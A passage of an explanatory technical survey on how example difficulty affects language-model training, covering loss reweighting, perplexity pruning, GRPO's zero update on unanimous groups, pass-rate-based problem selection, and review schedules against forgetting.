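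Taken literally, the formula gives the harder half of the passages twice the usual weight and the easier half none. Sow and colleagues report that this performs poorly in practice. Adding a penalty for uneven weights to the formula leads to LinUpper instead. Their easy passages were less useful than the others but still useful, like the easy boxes in object detection.

The table shows how the reweighting changes a model's average loss per token on held-out text. The model has 300 million parameters and was trained on text from seven sources.

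| Source | Equal weights | LinUpper |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 4.27 | 4.20 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 4.22 | 4.15 |
| Books | 4.02 | 3.96 |
| Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.85 |
| StackExchange | 2.49 | 2.50 |
| arXiv | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 1.66 | 1.72 |

LinUpper improved results on the sources with the highest losses and worsened them on computer code, which had the lowest loss. Results on code also worsened for the two smaller models. This is expected, because LinUpper gives less weight to predictable text and the model therefore learns it a little less well. The small gradients from code had been contributing to learning. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model is for.

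The mean loss over all seven sources fell from 3.13 to 3.10 with LinUpper, but rose to 3.19 with Quadratic and 3.21 with Extremes. On 19 reasoning and question-answering tests, LinUpper raised the average score from 46.6% to 47.6% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 51.1% for one with 7 billion. The larger model improved on 14 of the 19 tests. The gains are modest, but unlike RHO-LOSS and Rho-1, LinUpper takes almost no extra computing.

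In *ToReMi*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) changed how they treated high loss as training progressed. They labelled each passage with topics and tracked each topic's average loss, which provides a loss history even if the model never sees a passage twice. For the first 4,000 steps, they increased the weight of topics with above-average losses. After that they reduced the weight of such topics, reasoning that what is still hard late in training is probably noise.

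With a model of 124 million parameters, the method did better at judging grammar and sentiment but worse on some other language-understanding tests. To test how the method handles noise, Zhu and colleagues shuffled all the characters in the passages about technology. The two-stage rule then scored higher on average than both ordinary training and a version that always favoured hard topics.

### Pruning documents by perplexity

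Developers can also choose documents before training starts. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a passage with an average loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. Marion, Wang and colleagues (*When Less is More*, 2023) used separate reference models, with up to 52 billion parameters, to calculate the perplexity of each passage in a 7.6-billion-token sample of web text. They then trained new models on the passages with the lowest, middle or highest perplexities, keeping 10% to 70% of the text.

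Keeping the middle half of the ranking, without the easiest and hardest quarters, gave the best results. It lowered perplexity on test text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, while keeping only the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Keeping the easiest passages was never the best choice. A 1% difference in perplexity is only about 0.01 in average loss, but the benefit persisted in a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, which gained 1.5%.

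The three tokens show why text with a middling reference loss might be best for training. The reference model's losses on them were 0.01, 0.69 and 3.58, and the learnable token had the middle loss. Perplexity pruning uses only the reference loss, so it can remove noise and trivial text without any information about the model being trained. But it also keeps the middle passages after that model has learned them.

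Marion and colleagues also tried EL2N scores and a memorisation score, the share of 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly when given the 32 tokens before them. Selecting text by either score did not beat training on all of it. The best subset was again the middle of the ranking for EL2N, and the least memorised 70% for the memorisation score.

All the 124-million-parameter models trained for the same number of steps, equal to 4.4 passes over the full text. A model trained on half the text therefore went through that half almost nine times. The experiment shows that a smaller, better selection can be worth repeating, but it doesn't show that pruning saves training time.

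*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the reference model has to be large, using a model of 125 million parameters to prune the training text for one of 3 billion. It reports an average gain of up to 2.04 on later tasks, and the pruned run matched the ordinary one in as little as about 69% of the steps. Scoring with a small reference model takes little compute compared with training, which removes one of the main objections to selection in image classification.

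Most filters for pretraining text ignore difficulty. Marion and colleagues list the usual rules, which delete repetitive pages, pages full of special characters, text in the wrong language, very short or very long documents, and everything from blocked websites. Other pipelines use classifiers that rate quality, or remove near-duplicate pages. Wu treats quality, meaning correctness and cleanness, as separate from difficulty. A clear textbook page can be easy for a model, while a garbled page is hard.

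Filtering rules and loss-based selection overlap. Rules that delete garbled pages remove much of the text that a loss-based method would mistake for useful hard examples, and deduplication removes pages that would become easy once the model had read the first copy. Marion and colleagues pruned text that such rules had already filtered, so their 1% came on top of ordinary filtering. On unfiltered text, pruning by perplexity might have removed more noise, or kept more noise that ranked in the middle.

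### Autolearn

Pretraining filters separate useful surprises from noise before or during a large training run. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) applies the same distinction to a finished model that reads one document at a time.

It has three stages:

1. The model reads a passage, and the software computes its average loss per token. Passages above a threshold, set using material the model already knows, go to the next stage.
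2. The model writes questions and answers about the passage, covering background facts, the causal steps that the passage claims, and what would follow if it were true. It then checks each answer against what it already knows. The more surprising the passage, the more questions it writes, and the checking stops if a causal step or consequence fails.
3. The software trains the model on the questions and answers that passed. The more answers passed in a row, the more quickly the Adam-type optimiser adapts to that item's gradients.

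Choi tested this with Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 60 short scientific passages. Twenty contained facts the model knew, twenty described real discoveries made after its training data ended, and twenty were plausible falsehoods. The threshold perfectly separated the known passages, which had an average loss of 1.25, from the others, which averaged about 2.2. But loss alone could not distinguish the real discoveries from the falsehoods, because their losses were nearly identical.

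The questions and answers hardly separated true passages from false ones either. The model's checks ran to the end for 14 of 20 true passages and 13 of 19 false ones, and every flagged passage supplied some training material. The second stage therefore did not filter for truth, at least when a single model checked its own answers. Choi acknowledges that a false claim built from individually plausible steps will get through.

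To find out whether the model memorised wording or learned content, Choi introduced the perturbation gap:

perturbation gap = perplexity on a paraphrase / perplexity on the original passage

The paraphrase states the same facts as the original in different words. The gap is the paraphrase's perplexity divided by the original's, so perplexities of 22 and 10 give a gap of 2.2. If training lowers them to 12 and 4, the gap rises to 3, which indicates that the model has mostly learned the exact wording. If both fall by the same proportion, the gap stays the same.

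The gap was 2.204 before training and fell to 2.098 after training on questions and answers. Fine-tuning on the raw passages brought it no lower than 2.194, a change within the measurement noise. At a learning rate 20 times higher, the gap rose to 2.47 with questions and answers and to 2.94 with raw text. A lower gap does not mean that the model learned more. Raw text lowered the perplexity of the original passages by 17%, compared with 9% for questions and answers, but it also trained the model on the same sentences that the perplexity measure tested.

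In a more direct test, the model answered 21 questions about the new discoveries, 50 times each. It was correct 26.9% of the time before training, 29.3% after fine-tuning on raw text and 31.1% after training on questions and answers. Accuracy rose significantly on five questions and fell significantly on three. The largest gain, from 28% to 80%, was on a question about a gene linked to morning sickness. Adjusting the optimiser did not change the 31.1% average. Choi concludes that the question-and-answer format produced the effect.

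Both training methods used only the flagged passages, so this comparison does not show how much the surprise filter contributed. Because both methods taught the model some new facts within one epoch, Choi suggests that the filter helped by not diluting new facts with known ones.

After three epochs, the average loss on the 20 true discoveries had fallen by 8.7%, and four of them had dropped below the threshold, so the software would skip them on another pass. The loss on five passages that the model had never trained on also fell, by 4.9%. A single pass of fine-tuning on raw text cut the average loss from 2.19 to 0.62, far below the threshold. The filter would now treat those passages as easy examples, although the perturbation gap indicates that the model had mainly memorised their wording.

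## Reinforcement learning on problems a model already solves

In pretraining and image classification, the training data always includes the correct answer, so even an easy example produces a small gradient. In reinforcement learning, a language model has to produce the correct answer itself. It attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model already solves the problem on every attempt, the gradient is often exactly zero.

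### Why unanimous groups give no update

GRPO is the most common method of this kind, and Mohri and colleagues applied cost-aware sampling to it. Here a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The original GRPO divides each attempt's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but several later versions, such as Dr. GRPO, skip this step.

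Each attempt also has a direction s, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability that the model writes it. Moving the parameters along s makes that attempt more likely. For a group of G attempts,

update = (1/G) × sum of (advantage × s)

Suppose six of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.75, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. The update works out as 0.1875 times the contrast, which is the average s of the right attempts minus the average s of the wrong ones. With k right attempts out of G, the general formula is

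update = k(G − k)/G² × contrast

The update is zero when all the attempts are right (k = G) and when all are wrong (k = 0). The software therefore treats a problem the model has mastered the same way as one it cannot solve.

If a model makes G independent attempts at a problem and each passes with probability p, the attempts all pass or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this probability is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 66% at 95% and 92% at 99%.

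Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would produce no update. Even with groups of 64, 17% would produce none.

DAPO, another version of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and tries other problems until the batch is full. This saves backward passes, but the model still has to generate the discarded attempts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own one-parameter model. The models learned fastest under DAPO's rule, but it needed 3.5 times as many attempts.

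When every advantage in a GRPO group is zero, only the part of the update that comes from rewards is sure to be zero. GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty can still have a gradient.

### Why the signal peaks at a pass rate of 50%

The product k(G − k) counts the pairs of attempts in which one is right and the other wrong. A group has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of k(G − k) is therefore G(G − 1) × p(1 − p), and dividing by G² gives

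average factor = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/G)

This is largest when p is 0.5, where right and wrong attempts are equally common and the group offers the most comparisons between them.

Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation changes the factor for a single group from k(G − k)/G² to its square root. In a large group, k/G is close to p, so the factor is close to √(p(1 − p)). This also peaks at a pass rate of 50% but falls more slowly on either side. The factor is lower on average in small groups, because in many of them every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of 5%, the factor for groups of eight is only 54% of its large-group value.

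| Pass rate | Chance that all eight attempts agree | p(1 − p) | √(p(1 − p)) | Cross-entropy error, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the difference from ordinary training, where p is the probability of the given answer. Without the division, reward training raises p itself, whose gradient is p(1 − p) times the contrast. Cross-entropy training raises ln p, which cancels the factor p, so its gradient keeps growing as the answer becomes less likely. This is possible because the training data contain the answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to find it first. Both gradients shrink by about the same factor on easy problems, but the reinforcement learning gradient also shrinks on hard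 ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects when nearly all attempts in a group get the same result. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a lucky guess then gets as much weight as a sound solution. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observed that as accuracy rose, most advantages shrank towards zero while the few remaining failures received large negative ones.

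*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed reference, so that every right attempt counts as +1 and every wrong one as −1. Groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong then produce an update. Over many groups, though, the average update still contains the factor p(1 − p), because changing the constant subtracted from every reward does not change the average update. Subtracting the group's own average loses only 1/G of the signal for groups of size G, or an eighth for groups of eight.

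### Choosing problems by pass rate

If the signal peaks at a 50% success rate, training on problems near that rate should be faster. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) call p(1 − p) the learnability of a problem. At each step, their method draws four times as many problems as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest learnability. This selection is biased because the method doesn't reweight the chosen problems.

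They tested it with GRPO and with PPO and VinePPO, which estimate an advantage for each token. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school problems, and ORZ57K is a mixed collection of 57,000 problems. The last column compares how many steps were needed to reach the best accuracy of ordinary sampling.

| Method and training problems | Ordinary sampling | Learnability sampling | Reduction in steps |
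|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

Training time falls by less than the number of steps, because the extra attempts take time. For PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so 2.5 times fewer steps means training about twice as fast. VinePPO already makes hundreds of attempts per problem, and eight more attempts added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

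In *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) have the model attempt only 256 reference problems instead of every candidate. They estimate the pass rate of each other problem from those of the most similar reference problems, and favour problems with estimates near 50%. To save more time, they fill part of each batch with recent attempts from earlier steps, reweighted because a slightly different model wrote them. They store attempts at a problem for reuse only if some passed and some failed.

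Across six combinations of model and dataset, with three runs of each method, this method reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 23% to 62% less time, or 41% less on average. The comparison combines the effects of selection and reuse, so it does not show how much of the speedup came from targeting 50%.

Pass rates can also guide a single selection before the main training run. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first trains the model briefly on a random subset, then scores each problem by its learnability and by how closely the direction of its gradient matches those of the other problems. A model trained on 1,000 problems chosen this way from 17,000 averaged 42.4% on five tests, compared with 44.9% for training on all of them.

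### Giving guidance on problems the model never solves

Selecting for a 50% pass rate leaves out the problems that the model cannot yet solve, which can be a large part of a dataset. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in a collection of 17,000.

Researchers collected problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row and gave it the opening of a human-written solution to continue. For each problem, the software chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success, and the model then trained on the guided and original versions in equal numbers. The opening counted as part of the question, so the model was never trained to predict its words. Training the model to imitate the full solutions instead left it solving only 2.0% of the hard problems.

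The table gives accuracy on a single attempt. The first column of results is for the hard training problems, attempted without guidance. HMMT is a student mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT.

| Training problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easier | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
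| Hard, with guidance, plus 1,000 easier | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Without guidance, adding easier problems nearly eliminated progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards. The p(1 − p) factor explains at least part of it. In their smaller mixing experiments, the "easy" problems had pass rates of about 30%, which gives a factor of 0.21. The hard problems had a pass rate of 0.6%, which gives a factor of about 0.006, or 35 times smaller.

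Training on the same easier problems raised the AIME score by 12 points, far more than guidance did. Qu and colleagues attribute this gain to the problems being close in difficulty to those in AIME. So guidance matters most to a developer who wants the model to solve harder problems than it can now.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) also gives the model the opening part of a solution. It calls problems with pass rates near zero the "dead zone". It finds that the pass rate rises almost steadily with the length of the opening, so the length can be used to set the difficulty.

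### Starting from failed attempts

At the other extreme, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, treats a plateau at a high pass rate as a sign that the model has extracted what the task offers, and advises against spending more on it. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, argue that such problems still contain useful failures, which ordinary sampling rarely finds. A problem with a pass rate of 95% produces one wrong attempt in twenty. Their method makes these problems harder:

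1. Have the model attempt each problem 128 times, and keep the problems with 121 to 127 successes.
2. Take one wrong attempt at each problem and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. Have the model continue from each cut 32 times, and choose the cut with a pass rate closest to 50%.
4. Train with the problem and the failed beginning together as the question.

The experiment used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and the 7,500 MATH training problems. The model had solved 2,455 of these problems on every attempt and another 2,147 on 121 to 127 attempts. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

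| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147, from failed beginnings | 44.5% |
| 2,147 problems from a harder dataset, pass rates near 50% | 44.0% |
| The 2,898 MATH problems with 120 successes or fewer | 41.7% |

Ordinary training on nearly solved problems barely helped, as the formula predicts, but those problems became as useful as new ones of medium difficulty when the model started from its own mistakes. The last row fits the formula less well, because many of its 2,898 problems had moderate pass rates at the start yet helped much less than the medium problems from the harder dataset. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model soon mastered many of them, which would make the starting pass rate a poor guide to pass rates later in a run.

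The trained model recovered better from errors. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered the original model's accuracy by 12.0 points and the trained model's by 6.5. But a correct beginning also helped the trained model less, raising its accuracy by 12.1 points compared with 20.0 for the original, so it may have learned to rely less on whatever came before.

Finding the rare failures took 3.32 billion tokens, and choosing where to cut them took another 1.94 billion. Cutting every failed attempt in half made the second step unnecessary and reached 44.3%. The experiments cover only one small model and only mathematics.

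Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, create failures by changing how tokens are chosen. In four of each group's eight attempts, the software picks with equal probability among the few next tokens that the model rates as plausible, instead of favouring the likeliest. If the four ordinary attempts are right and at least one of the others is wrong, the group contains both successes and failures, and the update is no longer zero. If all eight are right, the update remains zero, so the method depends on the random choices causing some mistakes.

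A model with 4 billion parameters could already solve 82.5% of the MATH test problems before it was trained on MATH. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 21.5% to 26.6% with ordinary GRPO and to 41.7% with the mixed groups. The gain from ordinary GRPO shows that the model could still learn something from this dataset. An average of 82.5% can include many problems that the model solves only about half the time.

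### How far the 50% result holds

The derivation assumes right-or-wrong rewards, independent attempts and small steps, and it leaves out GRPO's penalty and its limits on each update. It also assumes that the contrast between right and wrong attempts is equally large for every problem. If the gradients of different attempts are unrelated, the contrast is larger in lopsided groups, because it includes an average over only one or two attempts. Sun and colleagues prove that the squared length of the whole gradient, including noise, is proportional to p(1 − p). The length is then proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), so a problem with a 95% pass rate gives a gradient 44% as long as one with a 50% pass rate, instead of 19%. Foster and colleagues show that, by this measure, dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on the pass rate.

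The peak is broad in practice. Between pass rates of 20% and 80%, p(1 − p) is at least 64% of its maximum, and *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are mixed. Kim and colleagues got accuracies of 44.2%, 44.5% and 43.9% when they aimed for pass rates of 25%, 50% and 75%. The 85% rule from research on learning has a different optimum because hard examples provide weaker evidence in that setting.

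A large gradient is also not always useful. Foster and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the improvement from one step, and they give the example of a question about a coin flip, which has the highest possible learnability although the model can learn nothing from it. When they tried their method on a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, many problems still had high learnability, but accuracy hardly improved.

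*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) provides the most direct evidence against concentrating on medium difficulty. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for mathematics on a single problem, repeated to fill every batch. Its accuracy on 500 MATH test problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, which matched the result of training on 1,209 problems. When they trained on one geometry problem, the training pass rate was close to 100% before step 100, but average test accuracy still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

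They also ranked the 1,209 problems by how much each one's pass rate had varied during an earlier run. Training on one problem at a time gave test accuracies between 64.0% and 74.4% for eight problems near the top of the ranking, and 71.4% and 72.2% for two near the bottom. Accuracy was only 54.0% with a wrongly labelled problem and 45.0% with one that was too hard, which fits the prediction that a model learns little from problems it never solves.

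The number of attempts explains part of this. The model made 1,024 attempts per step in 128 groups of eight, so even at a pass rate of 99%, about ten groups would contain both passes and failures. One of the problems was also hard for the untrained model, which gave the listed answer in only 6.3% of attempts. The problem asks for a wind speed whose exact value is about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8.

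Other parts of the gain did not depend on rewards. Wang and colleagues included an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probabilities over more tokens. Without it, accuracy improved little after the training pass rate reached its ceiling. The bonus alone, without rewards, raised accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%. They also found that, whether the model trained on one problem or the full set, much of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

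## What easy examples still do

The main objection to the claim that a small update means little contribution to learning is that an example's gradient may be small only because the model keeps training on it. When updates from other examples push the model's prediction for it away from the right answer, its own gradient pushes the prediction back, and these corrections can stay small if they are frequent. If the model stops training on the example, the corrections stop, and its loss and gradient can grow again. Something similar happened to the students who stopped testing themselves on flashcards they knew.

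### A model with two examples

Suppose a model with two weights, w1 and w2, predicts w1 × x1 + w2 × x2. It trains by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.5. Example A has input (1, 1) and target 1, and example B has input (1, 0) and target 2.

The weights start at (1, 0). The prediction for A is exactly right, so its gradient is zero. The prediction for B is 1, which is too low by 1. A method that selects examples by loss or gradient length would drop A. The table compares the results of dropping A with the results of adding the gradients of both examples at each step.

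| Steps | Trained on B only: prediction for A | Trained on B only: prediction for B | Trained on both: prediction for A | Trained on both: prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 1.99 |

Training on B alone raises w1 to 2, which also raises the prediction for A because A uses the same weight. Training on both examples takes longer, but the weights approach (2, −1), which fits both.

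With both examples in training, A's error never exceeds 0.5, and its gradient is zero at the start and almost zero at the end. But A causes the whole change in w2, from 0 to −1, because B's second input is 0 and so B cannot change w2. A's updates also lower w1 by a total of 1, so B's updates have to raise it by 2 to produce a net increase of 1.

Dropping an example with a zero gradient can also be harmless. If A had the input (0, 1) and the target 0, its gradient would also be zero at the start, but training on B would never change its prediction. Dropping A would also be harmless if the dataset contained a copy of it. The starting gradient is the same in all these cases, so it cannot show whether an example can be dropped safely. That depends on whether training on the remaining examples disturbs its prediction.

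### Giving easy examples more weight in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model on new data without the original dataset. The model may then lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) proposed reducing forgetting by giving more weight to the new examples that the pretrained model already predicts well.

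Their method, FLOW, computes the pretrained model's loss on every new example once, before fine-tuning, and gives the example the weight

weight = e^(−loss / median loss)

An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, one at the median gets 0.37, and one with twice the median loss gets 0.14. The weights stay fixed throughout fine-tuning. Other methods do the reverse and train more on high-loss examples, which Sanyal and colleagues expect to cause more forgetting.

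The table compares FLOW with ordinary fine-tuning. ResNet-50 is an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, are language models fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (old task) | 79.0% | 36.9% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, six new image datasets | – | 91.8% | 86.3% |
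| Gemma 2, programming (old ability) | 28.4% | 16.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 2, school mathematics (new task) | 24.5% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2, programming (old ability) | 38.0% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.2, school mathematics (new task) | 26.0% | 67.0% | 65.6% |

FLOW preserved most of the old abilities, but it lowered performance on the new task by about one point in the language models and more than five in the image classifier. Someone who cares only about the new task would do better with ordinary fine-tuning.

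Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Let e be the difference between the old task's best parameters and the new task's. A new example is hard for the pretrained model only if its input has a large component along e, and FLOW gives these hard examples the least weight. If the inputs are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and the method's scale is set to the median loss, their theorem implies that the data pull the model along e only about 19% as strongly as in ordinary training with the same total weight. The model therefore moves slowly towards the new solution, although it would still get there with enough training.

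Much of FLOW's protection against forgetting probably comes from giving less weight to hard examples, whose large gradients move the model away from what it had learned. The results are good evidence that hard examples can damage old abilities, but weaker evidence that the small gradients of easy examples preserve them.

### Review schedules for networks

Amiri and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a network stops training on an example. They divided the training data at random into a main set of 80% and two smaller sets of 10%. The network always trained on the main set. It also trained on one of the smaller sets for five consecutive epochs, after which the researchers swapped in the other to keep the amount of data the same. Later they measured how many of the withdrawn examples the network still classified correctly.

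Accuracy on these withheld examples fell as the time since their last review grew, and it fell further for examples with a higher loss at that review. Networks with better overall accuracy forgot less. The effect of delay was small, at most about three percentage points over ten epochs. The networks remembered the easiest examples longest, which supports reviewing them less often.

Their scheduler, Repeat before Forgetting, uses these three factors to decide when each example should return. It computes

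x = loss × delay / network's accuracy on validation data

and estimates the chance of recall with a function that falls as x rises, such as e^(−τx), where the software fits τ to validation data. It then chooses the longest delay that keeps the chance of recall above a threshold, usually 50%. If τ is 1 and the network's accuracy is 80%, an example with a loss of 0.1 can wait about five and a half epochs, while one with a loss of 0.7 has to return in the next epoch.

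The table shows averages over three tasks: judging film reviews, classifying small images and adding numbers.

| Schedule | Share of data used per epoch | Speed relative to ordinary training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 1.0 | 88.7% |
| Leitner queues | 67% | 2.9 | 85.9% |
| Repeat before Forgetting, 50% threshold | 49% | 2.9 | 86.8% |
| Repeat before Forgetting, 90% threshold | 76% | 2.4 | 88.0% |

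Both rows for Repeat before Forgetting use a cosine-shaped recall function. Amiri and colleagues consider the losses in accuracy negligible given the speed. But every schedule that skipped examples was less accurate than ordinary training, and the drop was smaller when the schedule was more cautious about review.

Forgetting also happens in language-model pretraining when a model sees the text several times. Prakriya, Yen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Pretraining via LFR Pedagogy*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for eight epochs on 9 billion tokens of web text. They recorded its perplexity on each 1,024-token block every time the block came up. Perplexity rose and later fell again on 25% of the blocks, and did so more than once on 82% of those.

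Their schedule, Learn-Focus-Review, removes easy text but brings it back once:

1. Train on all the text for one epoch.
2. Train on the half with the highest perplexity for one epoch.
3. Train on all the text again for one epoch.
4. Train on the 30% with the highest perplexity for five epochs.

With the same number of training steps, this schedule beat random sampling. After fine-tuning on a standard set of news sentences, the smallest model had a perplexity of 32.3 on that set, compared with 39.5 for random sampling, and a model six times larger had 23.8, compared with 28.6. The schedule both removes easy text and reviews it, so these results do not show how much the review contributed. Prakriya and colleagues also report a twentyfold speedup, but that is relative to OpenAI's original models, which trained for 20 times as many steps on a different collection of text.

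Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, adapted SuperMemo-2, an older algorithm for scheduling flashcards, to continual pretraining, in which developers update a finished language model with newer text. Their method, Spaced Repetition Training (SRT), handles old and new passages in the same way:

1. Select passages that are due for review, with a fifth of each batch reserved for old ones.
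2. Compute the model's perplexity on each passage before the update and convert it to a score from 0 to 5. A perplexity below 50 scores 5, and one of 5,000 or more scores 0.
3. If the score is below 3, schedule the passage for the next training step.
4. Otherwise, wait 1 step after the first success and 6 steps after the second. After that, multiply the last interval by the passage's ease factor.

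The ease factor starts at 2.5 and changes after each review by

0.1 − (5 − score) × (0.08 + 0.02 × (5 − score))

A score of 5 raises a passage's ease factor by 0.1, a score of 4 leaves it unchanged and a score of 3 lowers it by 0.14. A passage that always scores 5 returns at successive gaps of 1, 6, 17 and 50 steps. The method rarely trains on easy passages but keeps checking them.

The researchers tested the method with multiple-choice questions about old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. "Combined" is the average of the scores on old and new facts. TinyLlama is the smaller of the two models. The researchers did not test hardest-first review on Llama 3.2.

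| Training | TinyLlama, old facts | TinyLlama, combined | Llama 3.2, old facts | Llama 3.2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 33.7% | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 14.4% | 43.0% | 42.7% |
| A fifth old text, chosen at random | 25.2% | 19.4% | 46.2% | 43.0% |
| A fifth old text, hardest first | 27.4% | 33.1% | – | – |
| SRT | 49.0% | 34.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% |

Always choosing the passages with the highest perplexity gave the best score on new facts, 38.8%, so preferring hard examples helps when the goal is to learn new material quickly. But this method recovered little of the old knowledge. Atreya and colleagues attribute this to neglecting passages of medium difficulty, which the schedule keeps revisiting.

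The TinyLlama scores are hard to interpret. Several are far below the 25% that guessing would give on questions with four possible answers, so something besides lost knowledge, such as answers in the wrong format, probably affected them. The results also depended strongly on the settings. The score on old facts was 49.6% when 20% of each batch was reserved for old text, but only 23.4% when 35% was reserved. More old text should not make a model remember less, so differences between training runs may explain part of the drop.

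The gains for the larger model were smaller but more plausible. On a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.2 scored 77.6% before the update, 38.8% after training only on new text, 6.8% with random review and 76.7% with SRT. Each score after the update comes from a single training run. SRT took 15% longer than training on new text alone, and random review also needed most of that extra time.

### Easy examples first

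In curriculum learning, training starts with easy examples and moves gradually to harder ones. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made the idea well known in 2009. If curriculum learning works, easy examples contribute something early in training that hard ones cannot.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, changing only the order of the text. One order was random. The others sorted the passages from the lowest to the highest score on one measure, which was the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs. Passages with low scores mostly had a lower loss under trained models, so these curricula ran roughly from easy to hard. The easy passages did not always use simple language, because sorting by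 word frequency put passages with rare words first.

The curricula helped mainly in small models. With random order, the loss of the smaller models rose again late in training, and their output layers concentrated on a few directions. Sorting largely prevented this in models of up to 160 million parameters, but it made almost no difference at 410 million and little at 1 billion. Reversing the verb-variety order removed most of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of the sorting mattered.

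Sorting helped some skills and hurt others. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question structure by about 9 points on average, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlatives such as "at most" by about 14. Sorting also changed the order of subjects; sorting by frequency, for example, moved computer code to the start. Elgaar and Amiri therefore do not attribute the effects to difficulty alone.

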